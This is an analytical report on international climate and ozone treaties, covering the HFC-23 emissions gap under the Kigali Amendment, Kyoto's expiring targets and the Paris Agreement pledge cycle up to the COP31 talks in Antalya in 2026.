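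At the November 2026 meeting in Kigali (MOP38), supporters of the amendment focused on implementing it. The Friends of the Kigali Amendment, a coalition led by Rwanda, had relaunched that September. RNA News' *Global partners push to accelerate Kigali Amendment implementation to limit warming* (2026) lists the coalition's four priorities as universal ratification, faster implementation, more resources and partnerships, and stronger leadership from industry. Rwanda's environment minister, Bernadette Arakwiye, called for "a decade of delivery". Focusing on delivery is reasonable while many countries are only starting their national plans. But persuading the last 22 states to ratify would probably do less for the climate than tightening the limits for the 176 that have already ratified.

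A country that opposes faster cuts also has a good chance of preventing them, because the parties avoid voting. In July 2026 they held an extraordinary meeting over disputed seats on the Implementation Committee. Megumi Seki, who heads the Ozone Secretariat, hoped they would not need a vote, and they settled the matter by acclamation. Earth Negotiations Bulletin describes a vote as a potential first under the protocol, so Sentient Media's account, which implies that they voted in 2016, may be wrong. Governments this reluctant to vote on committee seats seem unlikely to outvote India or Saudi Arabia on faster cuts to the HFCs used in air conditioning.

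### What the reported figures show

World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. Until the end of 2022, most developing countries could raise their future allowances by consuming more, so part of the fall may have come from losing that incentive.

Companies in industrialised countries may have stockpiled HFCs in 2023, the last year before those countries' limit dropped from 90 to 60 per cent of the baseline. If developing countries were already consuming less that year while the world total was still rising, industrialised countries must have consumed more. The protocol counts imports as consumption even when a company only stores them, so some of the decline in 2024 may reflect companies using up stocks.

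### The HFC-23 gap

HFC-23 has no percentage timetable. It is mostly an unwanted by-product of making HCFC-22, and a tonne of it counts as 14,800 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Since 2020, countries that have joined the amendment and make HCFCs or HFCs have had to destroy the HFC-23 from their factories "to the extent practicable", and to report what each factory emits. Ending HCFC use in cooling will not end HFC-23 production, because factories can keep making HCFC-22 as a raw material for other chemicals.

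The protocol's scientific panel estimates HFC-23 emissions from measurements of the air, while its technical panel adds up what countries report and estimates the rest. In 2025 the two totals differed by 9,600 to 13,300 tonnes a year. That gap has the same warming effect as about 140 to 200 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, or roughly 10 to 14 per cent of the Secretariat's figure for all HFC emissions in 2020. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, some delegates at MOP37 stressed that the gap is larger than the uncertainties the two panels acknowledge.

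The experts have found no new industry or source that could explain the difference, which has been wide since 2015. That year, factories lost the market for the credits they had earned by destroying HFC-23 under a UN scheme. They would then have had less reason to run their destruction equipment, but the technology panel stressed that any link to the difference was speculative.

At MOP37, one delegation wanted the panels to provide more detail on the discrepancy in eastern China, where it also began around 2015. Others objected to naming a region, and the parties removed the reference. They instead asked for another update on the worldwide discrepancy and invited countries that make HCFC-22 to share their methods and figures voluntarily.

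The discrepancy remained in the update the panels presented at MOP38, where the parties only encouraged voluntary data sharing and asked for more analysis. This was a much weaker result than in the CFC-11 case, when emissions from eastern China fell sharply within about a year of the first published evidence. Part of the difference may be legal, since making new CFC-11 for foam was clearly banned, while a government can argue about how much destruction of HFC-23 is "practicable".

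### Monitoring and other unfinished business

More monitoring stations would help scientists find where the missing HFC-23 comes from. In 2022 the Ozone Secretariat reported almost no coverage in South America, most of Africa, Eastern Europe, and western, southern and central Asia, among other regions. An advisory committee then identified ten possible locations for stations. At MOP37 the parties allowed the Secretariat to spend up to $100,000 on evaluating sites and preparing next steps, with the consent of the countries concerned.

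The parties left MOP38 without deciding on the stations. Until they decide, a factory in much of the world could release HFC-23 with no station nearby to trace it.

The parties were firmer with North Korea, suspending its right to trade HCFCs with other parties in 2025. This was the first such suspension under the protocol. HCFCs have numerical limits, so a breach is easier to establish than a failure to destroy HFC-23.

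The parties could not agree on a decision about illegal trade, even one offering voluntary tools, and will return to the subject in 2027. Before MOP38, African countries had proposed a checklist for import and export licensing systems and a study of shared licensing software, while Canada, the European Union and others had their own proposal, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Issues for discussion* (2026). The parties did approve steam plasma arc, a new technology for destroying CFCs, HCFCs and HFCs.

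Nitrous oxide may be the next chemical to need an amendment. At a meeting in July 2026, Lesotho called it the last ozone-depleting substance that the protocol doesn't control and proposed a scientific and technical assessment. Lesotho withdrew the proposal during the meeting but said it might raise the matter again.

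## The Paris pledge cycle and the Kyoto experience behind it

Governments approached climate change much as they had approached ozone. In 1992 they adopted a framework convention without numerical limits, the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), and in 1997 they added the Kyoto Protocol, which had binding targets. The Montreal Protocol's parties can tighten its targets with a decision that binds everyone, but the Kyoto parties needed an amendment for each new set of targets, and the one they adopted in 2012 took eight years to enter into force. The Paris Agreement avoids this problem by letting each country set its own target.

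### Kyoto's expiring targets

The Kyoto Protocol set targets for the European Union and 37 countries that were either developed or moving from communism to a market economy. They had to cut their emissions to an average of 5 per cent below the 1990 level over the period 2008 to 2012. Developing countries had no targets, but they could earn credits by hosting projects that reduced emissions.

These targets covered only five years. The parties had to start considering the next set at least seven years before the first period ended, according to the Centre for Science and Environment, an Indian research group. They began in 2005 but did not adopt new targets until 8 December 2012, in Doha, about three weeks before the period ended.

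The Doha Amendment set targets for 2013 to 2020, but it could enter into force only ninety days after three-quarters of the protocol's parties, or 144 countries, had accepted it, according to the UNFCCC. Countries without targets counted towards this number, and many of them had little reason to hurry. In August 2017, more than halfway through the period, only 80 countries had accepted it, according to *Doha Amendment Reaches 80 Ratifications* (2017), a notice from IISD, a sustainable development institute. Climate Home News' *Nigeria, Jamaica bring closure to the Kyoto Protocol era, in last-minute dash* (2020) reports that Nigeria, which had no target, became the 144th on 2 October 2020, hours before the deadline. The amendment entered into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered, according to the United Nations' official notice, *Doha Amendment to the Kyoto Protocol*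 (2020).

Negotiators had anticipated this problem. A draft from UNFCCC (2010) included an option to apply the new targets to all parties provisionally as soon as the first period ended. But this option was in brackets, which mark text that negotiators have not agreed on. In Doha, the parties let each country decide whether to apply the new targets provisionally.

The delay probably made little difference to emissions, because the European Union had already put its 2020 target into its own laws. The more serious weakness was that the targets expired. The Kyoto parties have set no targets for the years after 2020, so they have had no limits under the protocol since then, whereas the Montreal Protocol's parties keep their existing limits if they do nothing.

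### Why governments turned to self-set pledges

In December 2011, a year before the Doha meeting, governments decided in Durban to negotiate a new agreement "applicable to all Parties". The slow ratification of the Doha Amendment therefore can't be the main reason for the Paris design.

Governments mainly wanted to replace Kyoto because its targets covered too few countries. In July 1997, a few months before the Kyoto meeting, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution opposing any climate treaty that set limits for developed countries but none for developing ones. The Clinton administration signed the protocol but never sent it to the Senate, where it would have needed two-thirds of the votes, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. Canada later withdrew, and Japan and Russia declined to take on targets for the second commitment period. China, by then the largest emitter, had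 never had a target.

The Senate also influenced the wording of the Paris Agreement. President Barack Obama could not expect two-thirds of senators to approve binding emission targets, so US negotiators needed a text that he could accept without a Senate vote. Near the end of the conference, they objected to a draft stating that developed countries "shall" adopt economy-wide cuts. The UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement*, as adopted, uses "should" instead.

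The United States was not the only obstacle. According to *Paris+10 diagnosis* (Torres Gunfaus, Deprez and Kauffmann, 2025), governments at the 2009 Copenhagen meeting had rejected a deal worked out by a small club of countries. The old division between developed and developing countries fitted the world economy less and less well, but governments could not agree on a formula to replace it. Letting each country decide its own contribution removed the need for a formula.

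Governments had also seen one another's offers before they settled the text. In 2013 and 2014 their yearly climate conference, the COP, invited every country to submit an intended pledge before the Paris meeting, according to *10 Years of the Paris Agreement* (2025), a review by the US climate policy group C2ES. The agreement entered into force in November 2016, less than a year after its adoption. Other countries don't have to ratify later pledges. A government submits its pledge, and the secretariat records it in a public registry.

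### What the agreement requires

The table separates what each article requires from what it leaves to governments.

| Article | What is required | What is left open |
|---|---|---|
| 4(2) | Prepare, submit and maintain a pledge, and pursue measures aimed at meeting it | The type of target and the choice of measures |
| 4(3) | Each pledge "will represent a progression" and reflect the "highest possible ambition" | How large the improvement is |
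| 4(9) | Submit a pledge every five years, informed by the global stocktake | How much the stocktake changes the pledge |
| 4(11) | Nothing | Whether to strengthen a pledge early |
| 13 | Report emissions and progress, and take part in reviews | How much detail developing countries with limited capacity provide |
| 14 | Review collective progress every five years | How each country responds |
| 15 | Maintain a committee to promote compliance | How a country responds to the committee |
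| 28 | Wait three years after joining before giving notice of withdrawal, then one more year | Whether to stay |

A government breaks the Paris Agreement if it submits no pledge, but not necessarily if it misses its target. In an advisory opinion in July 2025, the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's highest court, said a government must make its best efforts and take measures "reasonably capable" of achieving its pledge, but doesn't have to guarantee the result.

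Article 4(11) allows a party to change its pledge at any time "with a view to enhancing its level of ambition". It does not mention weakening a pledge. In 2017, when the US government was considering a weaker target, lawyers disagreed about whether the article prohibits this.

The Paris Agreement's duties on reporting are firmer than those on cutting emissions. Under Article 13, experts review whether each country's report follows the common rules and whether the country is carrying out its pledge, but they have no mandate to judge whether the pledge was large enough. Developing countries can report less where they lack capacity. *The Paris Agreement Turns 10* (Kustova, Dietz and colleagues, 2025) finds that nobody oversees how these countries deal with the gaps. It also warns that there may be too few qualified reviewers for nearly 200 reports every two years.

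The stocktake under Article 14 does not assess individual countries either. In the first one, the parties acknowledged that they were not on track and that limiting warming to 1.5°C would require cutting global emissions from their 2019 level by 43 per cent by 2030 and 60 per cent by 2035. But they did not divide these cuts among themselves, and each government responds "in a nationally determined manner".

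Article 15 requires the compliance committee to be "non-adversarial and non-punitive". Under rules the parties adopted in 2018, the committee takes up a case when a country has failed to submit a pledge or a mandatory report, but it may not examine the content of pledges. It can advise the country, recommend an action plan or issue a finding of fact. It has no power comparable to the Montreal parties' ability to suspend a country's trading rights.

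A country must wait three years after becoming a party to the Paris Agreement before it can give notice of withdrawal, which takes effect a year later. The agreement took effect in November 2016, so the United States could not leave until November 2020. It rejoined in February 2021 and gave notice again in January 2025, after the three-year wait had passed, so it left only one year later. A country that withdraws from the 1992 framework convention also leaves the Paris Agreement.

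### How free governments are to choose their targets

The agreement generally uses "shall" for duties and "should" for recommendations, but Article 4(3) uses "will". It provides that each new pledge "will represent a progression" beyond the country's current one. Some governments told the ICJ that this wording only encouraged progression and that the content of a pledge was up to them.

The court disagreed. It held that "will" is prescriptive here and that a country's pledges "must become more demanding over time". It also held that governments have only limited discretion over how ambitious their pledges are. Each must do its utmost, and the pledges together must be capable of limiting warming to 1.5°C. IISD's *ICJ Sets Legal Benchmark for Climate Action* (2025) reports that the judges adopted the opinion unanimously. The opinion is not binding, China Daily notes, but national courts may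 rely on it.

The court based this reading partly on the agreement's purpose and partly on states' general duty to prevent serious environmental harm. It also argued that the transparency rules would be meaningless if governments could put whatever they liked in their pledges. This last argument seems weak, because reporting lets voters and other countries see whether a government is meeting its target, even one it chose freely. Kustova and colleagues describe the agreement as relying on such transparency and peer pressure, with no binding benchmarks.

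The court's test is also hard to apply to a single country. If all the pledges together are too weak, any government can argue that others should close the gap. The court wrote that the standard depends on a country's past emissions, level of development and circumstances, but gave no formula for combining these. Under the opinion, a government would find it hard to defend a pledge clearly weaker than its last. But a government that improves its pledge by 1 per cent has arguably met the progression requirement, so a critic would have to show that it could have done more.

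### One turn of the cycle

Governments completed the first full cycle of stocktake, pledges and progress reports in 2025. The dates below run from that first stocktake to the next round of pledges.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2021–2023 | First global stocktake, which ended in Dubai in December 2023 |
| December 2024 | First two-yearly progress reports due |
| February 2025 | New pledges due, with targets for 2035 |
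| December 2026 | Second progress reports due |
| 2028 | Second global stocktake ends |
| By early 2030 | Next pledges due, with targets for 2040 |

The February 2025 deadline, which C2ES (2026) confirms, comes from a decision requiring parties to submit pledges 9 to 12 months before the relevant conference. The lead time is meant to let the secretariat add up the pledges and other governments study them.

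Most governments missed the deadline. By the end of September 2025, only 64 of the 195 parties had submitted a new pledge, according to the UNFCCC's *2025 NDC Synthesis Report* (2025). The late governments had arguably broken a binding rule, because Article 4(9) refers to the decision that set the deadline. But they risked little more than criticism, since the agreement has no penalties.

The cycle also responds slowly to bad news. The parties acknowledged in 2023 that they were off track, and the pledges that followed set targets for 2035, twelve years later. A government can act sooner by strengthening its existing target, but it doesn't have to. Of the 64 parties that had submitted pledges, 88 per cent said the stocktake had informed their pledges. This shows that governments read the results, though some may have planned the same targets anyway.

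### Why progression is hard to check

To tell whether a country's new pledge is stronger than its last, one needs to know how much each would allow it to emit. This is simple when both pledges promise a percentage cut in all greenhouse gases from the same past year. But Kustova and colleagues find wide differences in the baselines, target years and methods that countries use. By 2024, 111 of the 195 parties had also submitted pledges that depended partly on foreign money or other support.

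The table shows how these choices can mislead. The examples are invented, with emissions in arbitrary units.

| What complicates the comparison | Old pledge | New pledge | Emissions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The baseline is a forecast, which has risen | 30% below a forecast of 200 | 35% below a forecast of 230 | Rise from 140 to 149.5 |
| The target is for emissions per unit of GDP | 45% below the 2005 level | 50% below the 2005 level | Rise by 16% if GDP grows 5% a year for five years |
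| The new pledge covers more gases | 40% cut in carbon dioxide only | 35% cut in all gases | Fall from 68 to 65 |
| Part of the old pledge depended on foreign funding | 20% cut, or 40% with funding | 30% cut with no conditions | Change from 80, or 60 with funding, to 70 |

The third example assumes the country starts with 80 units of carbon dioxide and 20 of other gases, which would stay constant under the old pledge. The fourth assumes a baseline of 100.

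In the first two cases, both the percentage and the allowed emissions rise. In the third, the percentage falls but the pledge is stronger. The fourth pledge is stronger than the old one if there is no foreign funding, but weaker if there is.

A new pledge can allow higher emissions without being a step backwards. For a poor country with a fast-growing economy, a 35 per cent cut from an honest forecast may well be more demanding than a 30 per cent cut from an earlier forecast. But the government usually makes the forecast itself, and a high forecast makes its pledge look better.

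The parties have dealt with part of this problem. Under guidance they adopted in 2018, each country must explain how its pledge represents a progression and why it considers the pledge fair and ambitious. The UNFCCC found that 91 per cent of the 64 parties had provided the required information with their pledges, and that 89 per cent had targets covering the whole economy, up from 81 per cent in their previous pledges. Outside analysts can therefore often work out what a pledge means in tonnes. But each government writes its own explanation, and the compliance committee cannot reject it.

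The progression rule also compares a country's pledge only with its own previous one. A government that started with a weak target can satisfy the rule with another weak target, while one that started with an ambitious target has less room to improve. Governments may therefore promise less than they expect to achieve, to leave room for a stronger pledge in the next round.

### The dispute over the features of pledges

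In 2018 the parties also agreed to revisit in 2024 the "features" of pledges, meaning the characteristics all pledges should share. That year they postponed the discussion to COP31, which met in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026.

*Parties clash over 'features' of nationally determined contributions* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports that the European Union, the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Norway, Canada and New Zealand wanted future pledges to be quantifiable and comparable. So did the groups representing small island states and the least developed countries. India, Egypt, the African Group, the Arab Group and the Like-Minded Developing Countries, for which China spoke, opposed new guidance. Chatterjee was writing for Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries' interests, but this account still places some of the world's poorest countries on the same side as Europe.

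China said that comparing pledges would be "intrusive" and that the ICJ's opinion went far beyond the agreement. The opponents also stressed that pledges cover more than emission cuts, including money for poorer countries and adaptation to a warmer climate. They argued that common features would treat developed and developing countries alike.

Egypt made the strongest case against the proposal. Its delegates said that nobody had defined a pledge "aligned" with 1.5°C, and that doing so would require governments to work out each country's fair share. They are right that this step is missing, and the ICJ's opinion lacks it too. They also pointed out that a country could submit a pledge with very elaborate features and "still have no ambition".

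This is a good reason not to expect too much from common features, but a weaker reason to reject them. The parties could require every country to state its target in tonnes for the target year, the gases the target covers and the part that depends on foreign support. Each country would still choose its own number, and a developing country could choose one that allows its emissions to grow. Others could then at least see whether a country's new target was stronger than its last. Some governments may oppose comparable pledges because they don't want that comparison to be so easy.

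The two sides also could not agree on when to continue. The officials leading the talks proposed resuming at the next annual conference, but several developing countries wanted to close the subject in Antalya, and developed countries wanted to return to it in June 2027. *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026) reports that the parties reached no consensus. The item therefore moves automatically to the next session's agenda.

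The parties also failed to agree on a programme for faster emission cuts, partly because Russia and the Arab Group objected to its proposed link with the stocktake (Chatterjee, 2026, *Failure to agree on continuation of Mitigation Work Programme*). The parties rejected the conference's overall political text too (Carbon Brief, 2026, *COP31*). If they settle the features of pledges in 2027 or 2028, governments could still use the new guidance for pledges due by early 2030.

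## Three rounds of Paris pledges, 2015 to 2026

Governments have submitted Paris pledges in three rounds, in 2015–2016, 2020–2022 and 2025–2026. Most took part each time, but they have become less punctual, and the latest pledges have done little to lower projected warming. UNEP now projects much less warming by 2100 than it did in 2015. Cheaper solar power, national policies and changes in how researchers calculate the projection explain much of that fall, so the pledge cycle probably caused only part of it.

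### 2015–2016: the first pledges

The European Union and the United States submitted their first pledges in March 2015, China in June and India in October, all before the treaty existed. By April 2016, 189 countries had submitted pledges. When a country joined the Paris Agreement, its early pledge became official unless it submitted a different one.

The EU promised to cut its emissions by at least 40 per cent from 1990 levels by 2030, and the United States promised a cut of 26 to 28 per cent from 2005 levels by 2025. China promised that its carbon dioxide emissions would peak around 2030 and that it would emit less per unit of GDP.

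UNEP compared the first pledges with existing policies, since there were no earlier Paris pledges to compare them with. It estimated that the pledges would lower emissions in 2030 by 4 to 6 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, but emissions would still be 12 to 14 billion tonnes above a path that limits warming to 2°C. Governments had therefore promised between a fifth and a third of the extra cuts needed to meet that limit.

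### 2020–2022: updates, the Glasgow request and a step backwards

Countries with targets for 2025 had to submit new ones by 2020. Most countries already had targets for 2030 and only had to "communicate or update" them, so a government could meet the deadline by resubmitting the same target. About 75 parties submitted something by the end of 2020. The pandemic delayed the Glasgow conference until November 2021, and by then the number had doubled to about 150.

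UNEP compared the pledges that 120 countries had submitted by the end of September 2021 with their earlier ones.

| Effect on the country's emissions in 2030 | Share of new pledges | Share of world emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Lower than under the first pledge | 49% | 32% |
| No lower | 18% | 13% |
| Too little information to compare | 33% | 7% |

Some of the increases were large. The EU raised its 2030 target from 40 to 55 per cent, and Japan raised its target from 26 to 46 per cent below the 2013 level. After President Joe Biden took office, the United States promised a cut of 50 to 52 per cent by 2030. Yet UNEP estimated that the new and announced pledges together would reduce projected 2030 emissions by only 7.5 per cent. Limiting warming to 2°C required a 30 per cent reduction, and limiting it to 1.5°C required 55 per cent.

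In Glasgow the parties responded by asking every government to "revisit and strengthen" its 2030 target by the end of 2022, three years before the next round was due. Governments were free to ignore the request, and only 24 had submitted a new or updated pledge by late September 2022. Australia raised its target from 26–28 per cent to 43 per cent and India strengthened its pledge, but UNEP found that the pledges made since Glasgow lowered projected 2030 emissions by less than 1 per cent.

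Brazil's pledge became weaker in this round even though its percentage stayed the same.

| Brazil's pledge | Cut by 2030 | 2005 baseline (billion tonnes) | Emissions allowed in 2030 (billion tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 43% | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| December 2020 | 43% | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| April 2022 | 50% | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| November 2023 | 53% | 2.6 | 1.2 |

The higher baseline came from a revised national inventory. Countries should correct their inventories when they have better data, but Brazil kept the same percentage cut, which let it emit about 400 million tonnes more in 2030 than it had first promised. Its pledge returned to the original level only in 2023, after a change of government.

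Mexico did something similar on a smaller scale in December 2020, when it kept its 22 per cent cut but measured it from a higher forecast. Greenpeace challenged this in a Mexican court, which suspended the new pledge in 2021. The government submitted a stronger one a year later. Other parties to the Paris Agreement had no comparable way to stop either country.

### 2025–2026: a late third round

Pledges with targets for 2035 were due in February 2025. According to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2025), 5 per cent of countries met the deadline, compared with about 40 per cent for the 2020 deadline.

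| Date | Parties with a new pledge |
|---|---|
| February 2025 (deadline) | About 10 |
| End of September 2025 | 64 |
| November 2025 | 113 |
| 27 March 2026 | More than 130 |
| July 2026 | About 150 |
| August 2026 | 154 |
| 18 November 2026 | 167 |

Some of the jump in autumn 2025 comes from how parties are counted. The EU submits one pledge for itself and its 27 member states, so the 86 pledges that IISD reported that November represented 113 parties. The March figure is from the International Energy Agency's page *The new round of NDCs does not imply stronger annual emissions reductions*.

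In July 2026 the agreement's compliance committee found that 45 countries still had no new pledge, according to Changemakr's *Quarter of countries still missing UN climate plans 18 months after deadline* (2026). Twelve of them had not answered its repeated questions about the delay, and the committee planned to invite them to its September meeting. By mid-November, 86 per cent of the parties had submitted a pledge, so most governments eventually take part.

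The delay still left governments less time to study one another's pledges before they met. China, the EU and India all missed the cut-off for the UN's 2025 synthesis. The pledges it included covered only about 30 per cent of world emissions, and the UNFCCC warned that this was too little to support conclusions about the whole world.

### What five large economies promised

The last column of the table shows how much a country's allowed emissions would change between 2030 and 2035 if it exactly met both targets.

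| Party | Target for 2030 | Target for 2035 | Change in allowed emissions, 2030–2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Carbon dioxide per unit of GDP more than 65% below 2005 | All greenhouse gases 7–10% below their peak | Unknown |
| European Union | 55% below 1990 | 66.25–72.5% below 1990 | Fall of 25–39% |
| India | Emissions per unit of GDP 45% below 2005 | 47% below 2005 | Rise of about 29% if GDP grows 6% a year |
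| Japan | 46% below 2013 | 60% below 2013 | Fall of 26% |
| United Kingdom | 68% below 1990 | 81% below 1990 | Fall of 41% |

China's pledge is a real change because it is the country's first target for cutting total emissions of all greenhouse gases. But the target doesn't specify the year or level of the peak, so a higher peak would allow higher emissions in 2035. India settled its pledge only in 2026, and its target for emissions per unit of GDP improves by just two percentage points in five years. It is hard to see how this meets the Paris Agreement's standard of "highest possible ambition", though India's emissions per person are still far below those of the other four.

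EU member states could not agree on a single emissions cut for 2035, so they submitted a range of 66.25 to 72.5 per cent. The lower figure falls on a straight line from 55 per cent in 2030 to net zero in 2050, and the higher figure on a straight line from 55 per cent in 2030 to the EU's 2040 goal of 90 per cent.

Counting stronger and weaker pledges is less useful in this round than in the last, because most countries moved to a new target year. A country whose emissions are already falling will nearly always promise a lower level for 2035 than for 2030, so it is more useful to check whether it promises to cut faster. The IEA finds that the new pledges, taken together, imply no stronger annual cuts than the 2030 ones did. Japan's 2030 target, for example, requires average cuts of 2.7 percentage points a year from 2013 to 2030, and its 2035 target requires 2.8 points a year after that.

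### The US withdrawal

In December 2024, in the last weeks of the Biden administration, the United States pledged to cut its emissions by 61 to 66 per cent from their 2005 level by 2035. President Donald Trump gave notice of withdrawal from the Paris Agreement the following month. When the withdrawal took effect in January 2026, the United States abandoned both that pledge and its 2030 target.

UNEP's lead author, Anne Olhoff, estimates that the change in US policy will add about 0.1°C to warming by the end of the century, according to ABC News' *UN projections say world is losing ground* (2026). Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) puts the effect of removing the US targets at 0.06 to 0.07°C.

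These estimates show how much the outlook worsens without the assumption that the United States will keep its promises. UNEP's projection under current policies did not rise in 2026, perhaps because it never depended on the United States meeting its targets. But US emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, far more than any other country's. UNEP attributes the increase to growing demand for electricity and a rebound in coal power.

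### How far governments used the stocktake

The 2025–2026 pledges were the first that governments wrote after a global stocktake. Most of the 64 parties in the UNFCCC's 2025 synthesis acknowledged the stocktake, and 80 per cent explained how it had informed their pledges. Three-quarters had numerical targets relevant to global efforts that the parties had endorsed, such as tripling renewable energy capacity by 2030, but fewer than half of that group referred to a specific effort.

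There is less evidence that the stocktake changed what governments were willing to do. Its outcome included a request to revisit 2030 targets by the end of 2024, but only 13 countries had updated theirs by September 2025, according to Carbon Brief. Those countries together produce less than 1 per cent of world emissions. Only a third of the new plans supported "transitioning away" from fossil fuels, the best-known phrase in the outcome.

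The size of the new targets also suggests that the stocktake had limited influence. The UNFCCC found that the 64 parties' combined emissions in 2035 would lie roughly on a straight line from their 2030 targets to their long-term net-zero goals. Most of those goals are older than the stocktake, so a government could have used the same line to set its target without reading the stocktake. The EU's range shows how mechanical that calculation could be. The stocktake may have helped more with coverage, since more pledges now apply to the whole economy, as the parties had encouraged.

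### The failed pact in Antalya

Disagreement over fossil fuels was also the main reason that COP31, the November 2026 conference in Antalya, ended without a cover decision, the general political text in which the parties set out a conference's main messages. The Turkish and Australian officials who led the talks proposed an "Antalya pact" with no clear reference to curbing fossil fuels. Carbon Brief reports that the EU, the UK and several countries vulnerable to climate change rejected it in the final hours. The conference ended on 22 November, two days late, and was the longest COP ever held.

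Chatterjee and Kung blame the EU, which they say threatened to walk out unless the text mentioned the transition away from fossil fuels. By their account, many developing countries disliked the pact's weak provisions on finance but were willing to adopt it. The EU reportedly claimed that 130 countries supported a "roadmap" for the transition, while negotiating groups that include more than 100 developing countries did not support one. Chatterjee and Kung rely heavily on unnamed sources and give little weight to the EU's reason for refusing. All the parties had accepted the transition in the 2023 stocktake, so a text that left it out would have looked like a retreat.

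Developing countries had a grievance too, because the parties also failed to agree on a proposed $120 billion target for climate adaptation. The parties decide by consensus, so either side could block the text.

The collapse left the parties without a joint response to UNEP's latest findings, published a month earlier. It did not cancel any pledge or move any deadline, and a cover decision could not have forced a government to strengthen its target. Governments made more progress where they did not need everyone's agreement. About 80 countries signed up to a goal of meeting 35 per cent of the world's final energy use with electricity by 2035.

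### Where the pledges lead

UNEP's 2026 report projects warming of about 2.6°C by 2100 if governments carry out their pledges and 2.8°C under current policies. Fully carrying out the pledges would therefore lower warming by only about 0.2°C. Climate Action Tracker estimates 2.6°C if governments meet their 2030 and 2035 targets and 2.7°C under current policies.

UNEP also concludes that the world can no longer limit warming to 1.5°C without a substantial overshoot. On the best path it still considers feasible, warming has a two-in-three chance of peaking no higher than 1.7–1.8°C and about an even chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) compares the cuts this path would require with those governments have pledged.

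| Cut from 2025 emissions | By 2030 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Pledges, if governments fully carry them out | 5–8% | 11–15% |
| Lowest path that returns to 1.5°C | 18% | 45% |

The second row may still understate what is needed. The path also depends on removing roughly 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air this century, according to the executive summary reprinted in a climate blog post, Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). UNEP is uncertain whether removal on that scale is possible.

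A second UN estimate roughly agrees with the first when both are measured from 2025. The UNFCCC's 2026 synthesis found that the pledges of 154 countries would cut global emissions by 6 per cent from 2019 levels by 2035, or 9 per cent including pledges that depend on conditions such as foreign funding, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed*. If emissions grew by 0.8 per cent a year between 2019 and 2025, the average UNEP gives for the past decade, those cuts equal about 10 to 13 per cent from the 2025 level.

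### Why the projections are not directly comparable

It is tempting to line up UNEP's projections for 2100 and read the difference as progress.

| UNEP report | Current policies | Pledges fully carried out |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | – | 3–3.5°C |
| 2021 | 2.8°C | 2.6–2.7°C |
| 2024 | 3.1°C | 2.6–2.8°C |
| 2025 | 2.8°C | 2.3–2.5°C |
| 2026 | 2.8°C | 2.6°C |

Projected warming under current policies rose by 0.3°C between 2021 and 2024, then fell by the same amount in 2025. Much of this movement must come from the estimates themselves, because governments did not weaken their policies and then restore them all in one year.

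Warming projections differ partly because researchers choose different odds. UNEP's 2015 figure was the warming that the world would have a 66 per cent chance of staying below. Climate Action Tracker assessed largely the same pledges that year and projected a lower figure, 2.7°C, because it used a 50 per cent chance and made different assumptions about emissions after 2030. A reader who compared one group's 2015 figure with the other's 2026 figure could conclude either that the outlook had improved by almost a degree or that it had barely changed.

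Projected warming also depends on whether conditional pledges are counted. In the 2024 report, it came to 2.8°C if countries met only their unconditional pledges and 2.6°C if they also met their conditional ones, according to UNEP Copenhagen Climate Centre's *Nations must close huge emissions gap in new climate pledges* (2024). Long-term goals make a bigger difference. Climate Action Tracker's 2026 projection drops from 2.6°C to 2.1°C when it adds governments' submitted and binding long-term targets, and to 1.9°C when it assumes that they meet every net zero goal they have announced.

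UNEP's warming projections fell by 0.3°C in 2025. Inside Climate News' *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action* reports that a third of the drop came from a change in calculation. UNEP said at the time that the US withdrawal would cancel another 0.1°C, which left about 0.1°C for all new pledges and policies in the rest of the world combined.

The pledge figure rose again in 2026 because UNEP removed the US targets and revised its estimates of past emissions. Other countries' pledges had little to do with the increase. ABC News puts it at about 0.1°C, apparently measured from the upper end of the 2025 range. At almost the same time, the UNFCCC lowered its estimate of the emissions cut by 2035 from 10 per cent to 6 per cent, partly because it also dropped the United States and partly because its earlier estimate relied on guesses about what many late countries would promise.

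UNEP's "emissions gap", the distance between the pledges and a safer path, shrank because UNEP changed the path. Under the definition UNEP used until 2025, the gap to 1.5°C in 2035 would now be 25 billion tonnes. Under the new definition it is 16 billion, because the new path allows a larger overshoot, as the summary on Desdemona Despair shows. UNEP had good reason to drop a path the world could no longer follow, but the smaller gap reflects a less demanding goal and no extra effort by governments.

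### How much credit the pledge cycle deserves

Projected warming under current policies is probably the most useful measure of the cycle, since it depends on governments' actions rather than their promises. Climate Action Tracker put it at about 3.6°C in 2015. It had fallen to 2.6°C by 2021, stayed there until 2024 and is now 2.7°C. The improvement is large, but nearly all of it came in the first six years.

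UNEP says the Paris Agreement has played a "key role" in lowering the projections and spurring renewable energy, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (2025). In e-mc2.gr's *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action*, Bill Hare, whose organisation Climate Analytics helps run Climate Action Tracker, credits the agreement with steering national policies and public expectations. He expects global emissions to peak before 2030.

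The timing of national decisions supports this view. The EU, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States announced much tougher 2030 targets within a few months of one another, around the 2020 deadline and the Glasgow conference. China announced its goal of carbon neutrality in the same period. A scheduled deadline, with other governments watching, can explain why so many governments acted at once, but the price of solar panels can't, because it fell fairly steadily.

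Cheap solar is also partly a result of government policy. Panels became cheaper as factories made more of them, and factories made more because governments subsidised or required clean power. If Paris led governments to buy more panels, it helped lower the price. UNEP finds evidence that climate policies reduce emissions, and average growth in global emissions slowed from 1.7 per cent a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8 per cent a year since.

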